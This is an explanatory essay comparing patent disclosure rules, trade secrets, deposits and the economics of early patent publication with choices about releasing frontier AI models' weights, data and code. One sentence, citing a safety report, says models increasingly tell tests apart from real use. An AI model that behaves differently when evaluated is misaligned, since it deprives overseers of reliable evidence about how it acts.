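# Patent disclosure, compulsory licensing and secrecy orders, and what they teach about opening frontier AI models

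## What is the patent bargain, and what is a trained model?

A patent is an exclusive right over an invention, which a government grants for generally 20 years. Under what is called the patent bargain, the inventor must publish how the invention works in exchange for this right. Other people can learn from the description while the patent lasts and use the invention freely once it ends. Governments sometimes change these terms by granting a compulsory licence, which lets another firm use the invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment. They can also issue a secrecy order, which stops publication of an invention that officials consider dangerous.

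Similar choices now arise for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer can let anyone download its model, after which nobody can take it back, or keep the model on its own servers. Patent law has long had rules about what an inventor must publish in return for protection, and about publication that would do more harm than good. The comparison holds only in part, because a trained model is an unusual sort of invention.

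### One invention from filing to expiry

The transformer, a neural network design that Google patented, is a convenient example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of most state-of-the-art general-purpose models.

Google first filed for a patent on the transformer on 23 May 2017. This was a provisional application, which in the United States secures a filing date without starting the 20-year patent term. A full international application followed exactly one year later. The early date matters because an invention must be new when the applicant files. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a patent guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, warns that in many countries even the inventor's own earlier publication can destroy novelty, although some allow a grace period of 6 to 12 months. The inventors' paper on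 the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), went online on 12 June, twenty days after the first filing.

The patent office keeps an application confidential for about 18 months and then publishes it. The 18 months run from the earliest filing date on which the applicant relies, according to the American statute in *MPEP 0100*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual for examiners. Google's period therefore ended in late November 2018. The Canadian record of the same invention, *Patent 3144674 Summary* (2023), lists Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues as inventors and gives 29 November 2018 as the day the file opened to the public. In the United States, applicants who do not intend to file in countries that require publication at 18 months can opt out of it. The public then cannot see the application until the patent is granted, and may never see it if the application fails.

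In November 2018, a reader got the network's design but not the numbers that training produces, so anyone who wanted a working translator had to train one. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the American text of the patent, describes the design layer by layer. It explains how the network weighs the relevance of each part of a text to every other part, and gives the formula that marks the position of each word. For training, it points to a conventional technique and names an ordinary optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers.

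A published application becomes an enforceable patent only if an examiner finds that the invention is new, useful, not obvious to a specialist and of a kind the law allows to be patented. The description must also enable a skilled person to reproduce the invention. The United States granted the first transformer patent on 22 October 2019 and a second in July 2020, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a list of one inventor's patents. Canada issued the patent described above only in October 2023. Each patent is enforceable only in the territory where it was granted, but anyone in the world can read the published text.

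The exact limits of the right may also become clear long after the invention's description is published. The claims, numbered statements at the end of the document, set those limits, and applicants can revise or add to them while the patent office is still examining the application. The office received some of the Canadian patent's claims in December 2021 and others in February 2022, when the underlying description had been public for more than three years. The later claims cover a method of producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which resembles how chatbots write.

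Once the patent exists, its owner may forbid others to make, use, sell, offer for sale or import the invention. If the invention is a process, *35 U.S.C. § 154. Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* extends the ban to products made with it. No authority enforces the patent for the owner, who has to find infringers and sue them. The owner may instead sell licences or do nothing.

The American term runs 20 years from the full application, so the patent will expire in May 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees and no court revokes it first. Anyone may then use what it covers. The public gets the description of the invention much earlier, within about 18 months of the first filing. Competitors may study it while the patent is in force and look for a different solution to the same problem, which WIPO counts among the system's benefits.

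### Secrecy as the alternative

An inventor can decline the bargain, keep the invention secret and still get some legal protection under trade secret law. This protection needs no registration and has no fixed term, as WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets explain, so a well-kept secret can outlast any patent. The owner has to make a reasonable effort to keep the secret. WIPO's *Trade Secrets* page recommends non-disclosure agreements, secure computer systems and control over who sees important documents.

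Trade secret protection is narrower than patent protection. It covers theft, spying and breach of confidence. It does not cover discovery by fair and honest means, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the leading American case. The Court compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve. A rival may invent the same thing independently, or may buy the product and work out how it was made (reverse engineering). The rival may even obtain a patent on what the first inventor was hiding. European Union law also allows reverse engineering. According to IPPT's *Trade Secrets*, a legal guide, it is lawful to study, test or take apart a product that is on public sale.

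The choice therefore depends a good deal on whether the product reveals the invention. Competitors can examine a new hinge within days of its going on sale, while a process used inside a closed plant may stay hidden for decades. Software that runs only on its owner's servers is more like the process in the plant, and Google could presumably have used the transformer in its own services for some time without revealing how it worked. That is conjecture, since rivals were working on similar problems and might have found the design themselves.

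### Reward for inventing, payment for disclosing

WIPO gives two justifications for patents, which have long coexisted. The first is that patents reward invention. Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so without protection free-riders would take the benefit and fewer people would bother to invent. The second is disclosure. Inventors would tend to hide what they know, so the state grants them a temporary right in exchange for publishing it. The European Patent Office's *What are patents and what do they protect?* describes the same exchange, in which the owner gets exclusivity and must fully disclose the invention.

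The reward and disclosure arguments often support granting the same patents, but not always. If a company can hide a process in its factory and would have developed it with or without a patent, there is no need to reward the company with one, but there is still good reason to grant it in exchange for disclosure. With a new corkscrew, the written description adds almost nothing because anyone who buys one can see how it works, but the inventor badly needs protection because it is so easy to copy.

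The same split appeared in *Kewanee*, where the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether American states could protect trade secrets even though federal patent law exists to bring inventions into the open. According to Occidental College's *Kewanee v. Bicron brief*, the Court found trade secret protection compatible with the aim of encouraging invention, because a second incentive to invent does not disturb the first. Secrecy was harder to reconcile with the aim of disclosure, but the Court reasoned that abolishing trade secrets would bring no extra disclosure of discoveries that nobody could patent. It upheld the states' power to protect trade secrets, with two justices dissenting. IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024), a commentary on the decision's fiftieth anniversary, agrees with the result but calls the majority's main reasoning flawed.

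Which patent rules one would write depends on whether patents are meant mainly to reward inventors or to secure disclosure. Someone who cares mostly about reward will argue over how long and how strong the exclusivity should be. If disclosure is the purpose, the quality and timing of the description matter more, and an inventor who explains the invention badly has not earned the patent. The two justifications diverge sharply when an invention is dangerous. Publishing it harms the public, so the disclosure argument no longer supports publication, but the case for rewarding the inventor remains, and a state might well want to pay an inventor whom it forbids to publish.

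The timing of the transformer's patent filing and publication is consistent with both justifications, so it doesn't show which is better. The inventors put the design online within three weeks of the first filing, which suggests that the patent disclosed little that the public wouldn't soon have learned anyway. A defender of the patent system could reply that Google let them publish because the filing had already secured its position.

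### The parts of a trained model

A patent on the transformer covers a neural network design. A developer produces a trained model by running an enormous amount of data through a network of this kind. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Whenever the network makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm shifts the weights a little to improve its performance.

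Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages in developing a model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with feedback on good and bad answers. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

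So "disclosing a model" can mean several quite different things.

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model without its developer, adapt it to new tasks, remove its safeguards |
| Architecture | The design of the network, such as the transformer | Build an untrained network of the same kind and pay to train it |
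| Training data | The text, images, audio and other examples | Check what the model learned from; reuse the data to train another |
| Training code and methods | The programs, settings and techniques for preparing data and training | Repeat or improve the training, given data and chips |
| Evaluation results | The developer's tests of ability and safety | Judge whether the model is fit for a purpose, or dangerous |

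The rows overlap in practice. Weights are useless without the architecture and a program to run them, and developers who release weights normally supply both. Evaluation results are the easiest part to share and give a rival the least to build with, but Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

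Weights differ from the other parts in a way that matters for any comparison with patents. Somebody who reads about an architecture still faces the bill for training. Somebody who receives the weights has the finished product and can use it that afternoon, given adequate hardware. Yet weights on their own teach rather little. They are a very long list of numbers, and researchers still understand poorly what goes on inside the models that use them. A patent gives the public the explanation first and the use of the invention many years later. Releasing weights alone gives the use immediately and may never give the explanation. (Bengio and colleagues do not draw this comparison; it is an inference from how the two things work.)

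### Hosted access, open weights and full openness

Developers also choose how much of a model to release. With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's servers and never receive the weights. They may type into an app, connect their own software to the model, or in some cases pay to adapt it. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, and fix a fault for everyone at once. A rival can still train its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation.

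Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025. Users can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data at home, and a small team can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting without paying for a training run. A malicious user can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, where the developer can't see. A website that hosts the files can delete them, which will stop casual users but won't remove the copies other people have already saved.

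People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. The *Open Source AI Definition* requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the data. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Llama does not meet it, because Meta withholds the training code and licenses the model on restrictive terms.

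Even full openness has competing definitions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the label "fully open" for models whose weights, code and data are all available without restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative does not require the data themselves, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) points out. It asks for enough information that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The Initiative explains in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that it aims to enable full reproducibility without mandating it, and that others may demand more. The Linux Foundation instead grades openness in three tiers.

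The phrase about a skilled person closely resembles the patent standard, which WIPO describes as a description clear and complete enough for someone of ordinary skill to replicate the invention. But the Open Source Initiative asks for the weights as well as the description, and it cannot offer a legal right in return, so developers who meet its definition do so voluntarily.

A government could offer such a right, or attach conditions to protection that developers already have. It would then have to decide which parts of a model to ask for, who should receive them and how soon. Some parts could do serious harm if misused, and the government could not take them back once disclosed. What may the state ask for in return for protection, and when should it ask for secrecy instead?

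## How much must a patent teach, and could a trained model be described that well?

One sentence of the patent statute, 35 U.S.C. § 112(a), imposes three disclosure duties on applicants for American patents. The written description must show that the applicant had really invented what the claims cover. Enablement requires the application to teach a person skilled in the field how to make and use the invention. The best-mode duty requires inventors to reveal the best way they know to carry it out, so that they can't publish an inferior version and keep the good one to themselves. But since a reform in 2011, courts can no longer cancel a patent for breach of the best-mode duty, and an examiner can hardly know what an applicant has held back.

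A patent can meet the written description requirement without meeting the enablement requirement. For example, a chemist might set out the structure of a new molecule precisely, which proves that she had it in mind, without explaining how to synthesise it. For a trained model, enablement matters most because it determines what other people can do with the text. Congress imposed this duty in the first US patent law, the Patent Act of 1790, as the US Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023) recounts.

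### When experimentation becomes undue

A patent can meet the enablement requirement and still leave the skilled reader some work to do. In the nineteenth century the Supreme Court upheld a patent on making bricks from clay and coal dust, although brickmakers had to adjust the proportions to their own clay. In 1916 it upheld a patent on a process for separating metal from ore, although each new ore needed preliminary tests. According to the USPTO, the American patent office, the right question is still the one the Court asked in 1916, which is whether the remaining experimentation is undue or unreasonable.

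The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, listed eight factors for deciding whether a patent teaches enough in *In re Wands* (1988). The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) instruct examiners to keep using them in every field of technology.

1. The breadth of the claims. The more a claim covers, the more the text has to teach. In *In re Starrett* (2023), an applicant claimed a medium for storing data for telepathic communication, in wording that potentially covered more than 140 trillion versions. The claim failed.
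2. The nature of the invention. A drug takes more explaining than a hinge.
3. The state of the prior art. Applicants can leave out what other people have already published.
4. The level of ordinary skill. The imagined reader is a competent specialist, and specialists in some fields can fill larger gaps than in others.
5. The predictability of the field. An engineer can calculate what a longer lever will do, but a biochemist often has to make a protein to find out how it behaves.
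6. The amount of direction that the inventor gives. In *Starrett*, the examiner objected that the text did not describe how the claimed elements function.
7. Working examples. In *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), a claim to a botulinum toxin treatment covered response rates from 50% up to 100%. The patent gave at most three examples above 50%, and the patent office's appeal board found that a skilled reader could not get past 62% without undue experimentation.
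8. The quantity of experimentation. This may be a few trial batches or years of screening.

Examiners weigh the factors together, so strength on one can make up for weakness on another. The inventors in *Wands* won. They had claimed tests that used a class of antibodies, proteins the immune system uses to recognise foreign substances. Specialists had to make and screen these antibodies themselves, but the methods were well known, and the inventors had run the whole procedure three times and obtained a suitable antibody each time.

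### Twenty-six antibodies and a claim to all the rest

*Amgen* also concerned antibodies. The drug companies Amgen and Sanofi each sell an antibody that lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, a protein that breaks down the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. Each company held an undisputed patent on its own antibody, identified by its amino acid sequence. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents. These claimed every antibody that binds to a particular part of PCSK9 and blocks it, and Amgen sued Sanofi for infringing them.

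Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 such antibodies, but its claims covered potentially millions. It offered two methods for finding the others. The first, which it called the roadmap, was to generate a range of antibodies and test which ones bound to PCSK9, then which of those bound in the right place, and then which of those blocked it. The second, "conservative substitution", was to take an antibody that worked, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test the result.

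A unanimous US Supreme Court held the claims invalid. It accepted, as Sanofi had conceded, that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies. But scientists cannot always predict how changing one amino acid will affect an antibody, so anyone following either method would have to repeat Amgen's trial and error. The justices called the methods "little more than two research assignments". They borrowed an analogy from law professors, who imagined a combination lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions. An inventor finds 26 combinations that open the lock, claims every combination that opens it, and tells everyone else to try settings at random and record the ones that work.

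The Court summarised the rule as "the more one claims, the more one must enable". In 1854 it had applied the same rule to Samuel Morse, upholding seven claims to his telegraph but rejecting an eighth, which covered printing characters at a distance by electric current, however produced. Two other inventors lost under the rule after they made a poor lamp with carbonised paper, claimed all fibrous and textile materials, and sued Thomas Edison for using bamboo. An inventor may still claim a whole class after giving only a few examples if the text also identifies some general quality that makes members of the class work. Edison's rivals had found no such quality in fibrous materials, most of which failed as filaments.

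Amgen warned that a ruling against it would weaken the incentive to make breakthroughs. The Court answered that Congress had chosen the balance between rewarding inventors and informing the public, and that enablement had been part of that balance since 1790. An inventor in an unpredictable field must therefore choose between a narrow claim, which is easy to enable but which rivals can avoid with a slightly different product, and a broad claim, which a court may invalidate.

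### Patents on machine learning

American tribunals apply the same rules to machine learning, with mixed results. *Disclosing the Undisclosable*, a case-law review by the law firm Sterne Kessler, describes several decisions by the patent office's appeal board. In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the applicants claimed a model trained to sort users into groups. The examiner objected that they had not disclosed the algorithm. The board found that disclosing the training inputs and desired outputs was enough, because any specialist could pick a standard kind of model and train it by standard methods.

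In *Ex parte Lev* (2024), the board upheld the rejection of claims to a way of detecting anomalies with a generative adversarial network, a design in which two networks train against each other. It did so even though it accepted that such networks were a mature technology, with more than 10,000 results on Google Scholar, and that specialists in the field were highly skilled. The application contained no working example, and the examiner had listed 18 missing items, among them the architecture's layout, the weights and the loss function, which measures a network's errors in training. The board also rejected the applicants' argument that they need disclose only the novel part and could treat the network as a black box.

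European law requires that a skilled person be able to carry out the invention across the whole breadth of the claim without undue burden. The EPO's *Repeatability* (2019) summarises case T 161/18, in which an application failed because it lacked information about training data. The applicant wanted to use a neural network to convert a blood pressure curve measured at the edge of the body into the pressure in the aorta. The application disclosed only that the training data should come from patients of varied age, sex, build and health. It did not identify suitable inputs or provide a single usable dataset, so a skilled person could not reproduce the training.

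Later European decisions have treated that case as an example, not a general rule. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0048/24* (2025), the patent owner, Ebara, claimed a device that learns to estimate the composition of waste in a pit from pictures. The claim covered almost any image data as input, almost any property relevant to burning the waste as output, and almost any kind of machine learning model. During the appeal, Ebara submitted a detailed example with real images, an algorithm and measured accuracy. The board accepted that the example showed one way of making the invention work, but the example wasn't in the patent. In any case, it sorted waste into only three classes, while the claim extended to estimates with a precision of 1%.

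The board revoked the patent and insisted that machine learning has no special disclosure rules. It objected that specialists had no guidance about which combination to try first, and that trying every combination would have taken a research programme. It did not object to the work of training and testing any single model. The board added that a different patent might need less detail, because clearly defined inputs and outputs can let a specialist work out what model to build.

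Patent offices pay close attention to data. *Why US Companies Should Encourage Close Collaboration* (Todd and Hall, 2024) reports that the European Patent Office's guidelines now warn examiners about training datasets disclosed in too little detail to reproduce the claimed effect. The Chinese patent office went further in one case, according to JD Supra's *Taking a Cue from the "Unpredictable Arts"*. It took the view that a skilled person cannot recreate a model at all without a clear description of its training data.

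### Deposits, where words are not enough

Biologists met this problem long before AI developers did. WIPO's *Introduction to the Budapest Treaty* gives the example of a microorganism isolated from soil and perhaps improved by mutation and selection. Another laboratory could follow even the most careful description of the procedure and never obtain the same strain. Patent offices therefore began to require or recommend that inventors supplement the written text by depositing a sample with a culture collection. The same reasoning applies to cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing in culture.

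By the early 1970s many applicants were depositing the same organism in several countries, because they could not be sure which collections each patent office would recognise. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 lets one deposit serve for all its member states. There were 53 recognised collections in February 2026, according to WIPO's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty*. Each must accept material from any depositor on the same terms and keep it alive and uncontaminated for at least 30 years or until five years after the latest request for a sample, whichever is later. If the collection can no longer supply samples, the inventor may make a new deposit and keep the original date.

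The treaty largely leaves national law to decide who gets a sample and when. In the United States, the USPTO's *Furnishing of Samples* requires the depositor's restrictions on public access to end irrevocably when the office grants the patent. In Europe, anyone may request a sample from the day the EPO publishes the application, often years before grant. The recipient must promise to use the sample only for experiments and not to pass on the material or anything derived from it that keeps its essential characteristics. These promises last until the patent expires or the application fails. The limit to experiments does not apply to someone using the material under a compulsory licence.

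A European applicant who finds that too generous can choose what the EPO's *Implementing Regulations to Part II of the Convention* call the expert solution. Until grant, samples then go only to an independent expert. The requester nominates the expert, who must make the same promises. If the application fails, the restriction lasts for 20 years from filing. Without it, a competitor could obtain the organism while the applicant has no patent and may never get one.

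### Reproducing a language model from four kinds of disclosure

None of these decisions concerns a patent on a whole language model, so applying them to one requires inference. Much would depend on the claim. A patent claiming a network design need only teach specialists how to build and use that network. A claim to every model that can write working software would define its subject by what it does, as Amgen's did, and would probably fail for the same reason unless the developer could identify what makes such models succeed. Suppose instead that a developer wants to protect one particular model, and a skilled team elsewhere tries to reproduce it.

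With only a description of the architecture, the team could fairly quickly program an untrained network of the same design. The transformer patent disclosed about this much, and American and Canadian examiners accepted it as enough for Google's claims. To build a capable model, the team would also have to decide how large to make the network, what text to train it on and how to turn the result into a useful assistant. Published research now provides at least rough answers to many of these questions, but it did not when Google first filed in May 2017, five and a half years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The legal test is what specialists could do with the description at the filing date, so the same description would have enabled far less in 2017 than it would today.

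A full training recipe would remove most of the guesswork by giving the size of the network, the rules for cleaning and mixing the data, the optimiser's settings at each stage and the procedure for post-training. The team would still have to assemble its own data, and Sterne Kessler point out that identical architectures can behave differently after training on different data. For broad skills such as writing grammatical English, text from the public web would probably bring the team close to the original. Public text would help much less where the developer had used material that nobody else holds, such as its customers' conversations or thousands of answers it paid experts to write.

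If the developer hands over the data too, the team knows everything it needs and may still be unable to act on it. Take a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500 years to do the computing in this example. A university group with 64 such chips would need nearly eight years, and a company with 10,000 would need about 18 days. A frontier model takes much more computing.

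Patent law would probably still treat the recipe and data as sufficient. WIPO describes the test as whether the average expert "with access to the appropriate facilities" can reproduce the invention, so a steelmaking patent can assume the reader has a blast furnace. The Supreme Court also agreed with Amgen that enablement does not depend on the total time needed to make every version within a claim. A developer could therefore satisfy the law with a disclosure that only a few companies could use.

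Even those companies would get a similar model rather than an exact copy, since the same code and data can produce different models on different runs. This would not necessarily defeat a patent in Europe, where the EPO does not require a described example to be exactly repeatable if the process reliably leads to the desired product. The difference matters more for safety, because the two models might have similar average scores but different rare failures, so tests of one would be imperfect evidence about the other.

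A team that had the weights could skip all this work. At two bytes per weight, the hypothetical model fills 140 gigabytes, and the team could run it the same day on one suitable server. The team would still not know how to build another model, so in the terms of *Amgen* the weights are a single working example. They would support a claim to that model, and perhaps to close variants, but not to every model with similar abilities.

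Depositing weights thus hands over the working product along with any teaching it contains. A deposited cell line does the same, since cells multiply, which is why European law makes recipients promise not to pass them on. But cells need a laboratory to stay alive and must be physically shipped. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, and sending the 140 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than 20 minutes. A promise not to share them would therefore be hard to police. A patent owner could still sue a company that openly sold a service based on the model, but would struggle to find someone using a copy in private.

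### Proposals for AI patents

Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal collect several ideas for applying patent disclosure rules to AI systems that even their makers do not fully understand. They focus mainly on inventions that people make with the help of AI, such as a new drug. They think a system's opacity often makes the required step-by-step description impossible.

That probably overstates the difficulty. American patent law has never required inventors to know why their inventions work, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in a 1911 case about rubber tyres. A chemist can make a drug from its structure and a method of synthesis without seeing the model that suggested it. Similarly, a team can follow a training recipe without being able to interpret the resulting weights. The harder obstacles for a trained model are the data, the computing power and the developer's wish to keep its know-how secret.

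One idea uses cryptographic commitments. The applicant computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model's architecture, weights and training data, and records it publicly with a date. Any later change to the files would produce a different hash, so the applicant cannot substitute another model without detection. The applicant then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the recorded model produces the claimed result and reveals nothing else about the model. Bonadio and colleagues believe such proofs would satisfy enablement while keeping the model secret.

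They probably could not. A proof of this kind could show that the applicant had a working system by a certain date, which is useful evidence of possession for the written description requirement, but a skilled reader could not learn from it how to make anything. Amgen's claims failed because the patent lacked instructions that would reliably lead to the other antibodies it claimed, even though nobody doubted that its 26 antibodies worked. Proofs about large models also take far more computation than running the model. If the claimed invention is the model, a commitment hides what the patent is supposed to disclose, though for an AI-designed drug, a commitment might sensibly accompany a full description of the drug.

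Applicants might instead explain a model's behaviour with a simpler substitute, such as a decision tree fitted to its inputs and outputs. This could work for a system that approves loans based on a dozen criteria. No decision tree small enough to read would closely reproduce a language model's behaviour, and if one did, people would have little reason to use the original model.

Two other proposals would improve how patents are checked. Bonadio and colleagues suggest detailed logs of a model's development, which independent auditors would inspect under confidentiality agreements. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports a proposal to make inventors either build some version of an invention before filing or meet stricter disclosure rules for unproven technology. Outside experts would help examiners. A working example would have improved Ebara's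 application. But a developer would have to pay to train a frontier model before filing, which would favour the richest companies.

The closest parallel to a biological deposit is a deposit of weights or data. JD Supra's *Enabling AI-Assisted Inventions and the Black-Box Problem* recommends this where making an AI system transparent would cost too much or where its data are proprietary. Bonadio and colleagues would have applicants give the patent office cleaned training data, weights or a runnable program under strict confidentiality, so that examiners or accredited auditors could reproduce the result. They compare this to biological deposits, which, unlike a permanently confidential deposit, eventually become available to the public. Cleaning the data could also remove something the model's performance depended on, and a store of many companies' weights would be an obvious target for thieves.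 Setting a release date would nominally restore the public's side of the patent bargain, but weights released at the end of a 20-year patent would almost certainly be obsolete.

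## Does forced disclosure spread knowledge or discourage invention?

Until late 2000, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, according to *Patent Publication and Innovation*, an economics working paper by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022). It never published failed applications. Congress worried that American researchers were spending money on work their foreign competitors had already done, so in 1999 it passed the American Inventors Protection Act, which introduced today's 18-month rule, with its opt-out, for applications filed from 29 November 2000.

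More than two dozen Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication. They feared it would weaken small inventors against large companies and so discourage new inventions. To compensate applicants, the Act let them seek reasonable royalties, once they had the patent, from anyone who had used the invention since its publication, provided the patent's claims had not changed substantially.

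The Act gave economists a natural experiment, because inventors who filed a few weeks apart faced different rules for reasons unrelated to their inventions. Much of what economists know about the effects of patent publication comes from this change.

### More citations, and sooner

Each patent cites relevant earlier patents. Economists use the number of later patents that cite a given patent as a rough measure of how much other inventors learned from it.

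Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared American patents with their European "twins", which are applications for the same invention at the European Patent Office. That office had always published at 18 months, so the Act changed the timing only for the American twin. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

effect of the Act = change in citations to American patents − change in citations to their European twins

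If citations to the American patents rose by 20% and citations to the twins by 5%, the estimate would be about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the twins' increase removes the effect of anything that affects both, such as the quality of the invention or a boom in its industry.

The working paper covers 316,563 American patents. After the Act, they gained 5.7% more citations than their twins over five years and 14.7% more over ten. American patents also took 25% to 29% less time to collect their first few citations. The published version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), also reports more and faster citations, but estimates that the Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half, rather than the working paper's two years. An earlier draft, *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018), estimated that citations rose by 4% to 19% and the delay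 fell by 12% to 20%. Those ranges are close to the 2022 working paper's results when it leaves out the twins and compares American patents with their own earlier trend.

Part of the fall in delay follows automatically from earlier publication, because the researchers measure delay from the application date and other inventors can hardly cite an application before the office publishes it. The ten-year citation count is better evidence because it starts at publication. Over three years, though, American patents lost citations relative to their twins. The researchers point out that short windows favour the older patents, whose count started at grant, when patents usually attract a burst of attention.

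The European office had already published these inventions at 18 months, so the extra citations in the twin comparison must come from publishing the same information a second time, in the United States. Hegde and colleagues argue that inventors search foreign patents less thoroughly than domestic ones, and they have some evidence for this. When they used Japanese twins, which few Americans could read, the time to the first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins in the same test. Inventions filed through the international system, which puts applications in one central database, showed very little effect. If this explanation is right, publishing an invention for the first time should matter more than the twin estimates suggest.

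Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, relied on the law's start date instead. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patents filed shortly before and after 29 November 2000 to look for a sudden jump in citations. Publishing a year earlier raised citations by 12%. Another change at the same date could also have caused a jump, so they repeated the analysis with unaffected patents as a control group and reached broadly the same result.

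The extra citations did not generally come from further away, and the share from closely related technologies rose slightly. Citations in patents filed by specialist patent attorney firms grew twice as much as citations in other patents. Baruffaldi and Simeth conclude that early publication mainly helps people who already know where to look and can understand what they find.

### Fewer repeated inventions

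Congress had hoped above all to prevent duplicated research. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) tested whether earlier disclosure did so. If researchers learn about an invention sooner, fewer of them should apply to patent the same idea. An examiner who rejects a claim as old or obvious has to name the earlier patent that blocks it, so they used these rejections to count how many later claims each patent blocked.

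In three analyses, including a regression discontinuity and a comparison of twins, earlier publication reduced duplicated claims by 2.9% to 14.3%. The American records of rejections begin only in March 2008, more than seven years after the rule took effect, so they miss many of the relevant disputes. European records don't have this gap, and they show a smaller fall.

Perhaps some lawyers simply read the published applications and worded their clients' claims to avoid them, while the laboratories carried on as before. But Lück and colleagues also found that fewer applications were blocked and then abandoned, which is harder to explain by wording alone.

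To study duplication, Hegde and colleagues measured how similar each patent was to those that rivals filed 19 to 36 months later in the same technical subclass. After the Act, similarity rose by 12% at the midpoint of the similarity range but fell by about 2% among the closest patents. They infer that inventors stopped repeating each other's work and borrowed more from slightly different work. This need not contradict Baruffaldi and Simeth, since even the "distant" patents in this comparison belong to the same subclass. The fall among the closest patents is less certain than the rise elsewhere, because it appears in comparisons of classification codes but not of the patents' text.

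The working paper also reports that applicants abandoned up to 5.2% fewer applications. That figure is based on extending the trend from before the Act, without a European control group, because the twin sample contains only granted American patents. Using the same method, the paper finds that patents became somewhat less original and that owners renewed fewer of them. Inventors seem to have been patenting smaller steps, so more patents after the Act would not mean a proportional gain in knowledge.

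Patents can also be made more widely available without being published earlier. Before patents were online, the American patent office supplied collections of them to libraries around the country. Lück and colleagues report that Furman, Nagler and Watzinger found that patenting increased near these patent libraries after they opened. This evidence is useful because it is based on new patents instead of citations. But some of the increase could have come from people who already had an invention and used the library to prepare an application.

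### Research budgets after the Act

If inventors learn more from each other, they might do more research or less. A company can build on what its rivals publish, but its own research becomes less profitable when they can build on it too.

Hegde and colleagues found that the first effect was larger. Listed companies raised their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation (roughly 16 months) of extra delay their technologies had faced at the patent office. In the working paper, they equate this to raising the American tax credit for research from 20% to at least 26%.

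Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, a doctoral dissertation on the same Act, found the opposite. Affected firms cut their research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) by 10% to 13% compared with other firms. The cuts were larger where the Act had brought publication forward by more. The largest quarter of firms made no change, so the reduction came from smaller ones, as the Nobel laureates had feared. Smaller firms also lost market share, while the largest gained it.

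Internet stocks collapsed the year the Act took effect, which could easily have cut research budgets by itself. But Valentine's result held when she excluded high-technology firms and when she used European patenting firms as the control group. If the affected firms had simply run short of money, one would also expect them to have cut spending on rent, and they did not. Hegde and colleagues got similar citation results when they excluded software patents. The collapse therefore does not obviously explain why the two studies disagree, but they compared quite different firms.

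| | Hegde and colleagues | Valentine |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Listed American companies, including some without patents | Firms that patented regularly before the Act |
| Period | 1998 to 2003 | Five years before the Act and five years after |
| Which firms were affected | Those in technologies where the patent office was slow | Those whose own inventions had stayed unpublished for more than 18 months on average |
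| Smallest firms | Left out: the main estimate requires sales above $50 million | Included, and compared with the largest quarter |

Firm size may explain only part of the difference between the two studies. Small firms cut research in Valentine's data, and Hegde and colleagues left many small firms out of theirs. But even Valentine's largest firms only kept their research intensity steady, while the companies Hegde and colleagues studied raised it.

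The definition of an affected firm probably matters more. Valentine recorded the first publication of each invention anywhere in the world, so her affected firms had been keeping their inventions secret. Hegde and colleagues classified a company by the delays in its technical field. Many companies in fields with long delays had already published through the European office and had few secrets left, but they could now read their rivals' American applications sooner. Valentine's study therefore gives more weight to the harm from disclosing inventions to rivals, and Hegde and colleagues' study gives more weight to the benefit of reading rivals' applications.

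Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found that companies innovated more when they gained access to the science in other companies' patents, and less when their own patents risked revealing their business strategy. If both effects are real, the two headline numbers can both be right.

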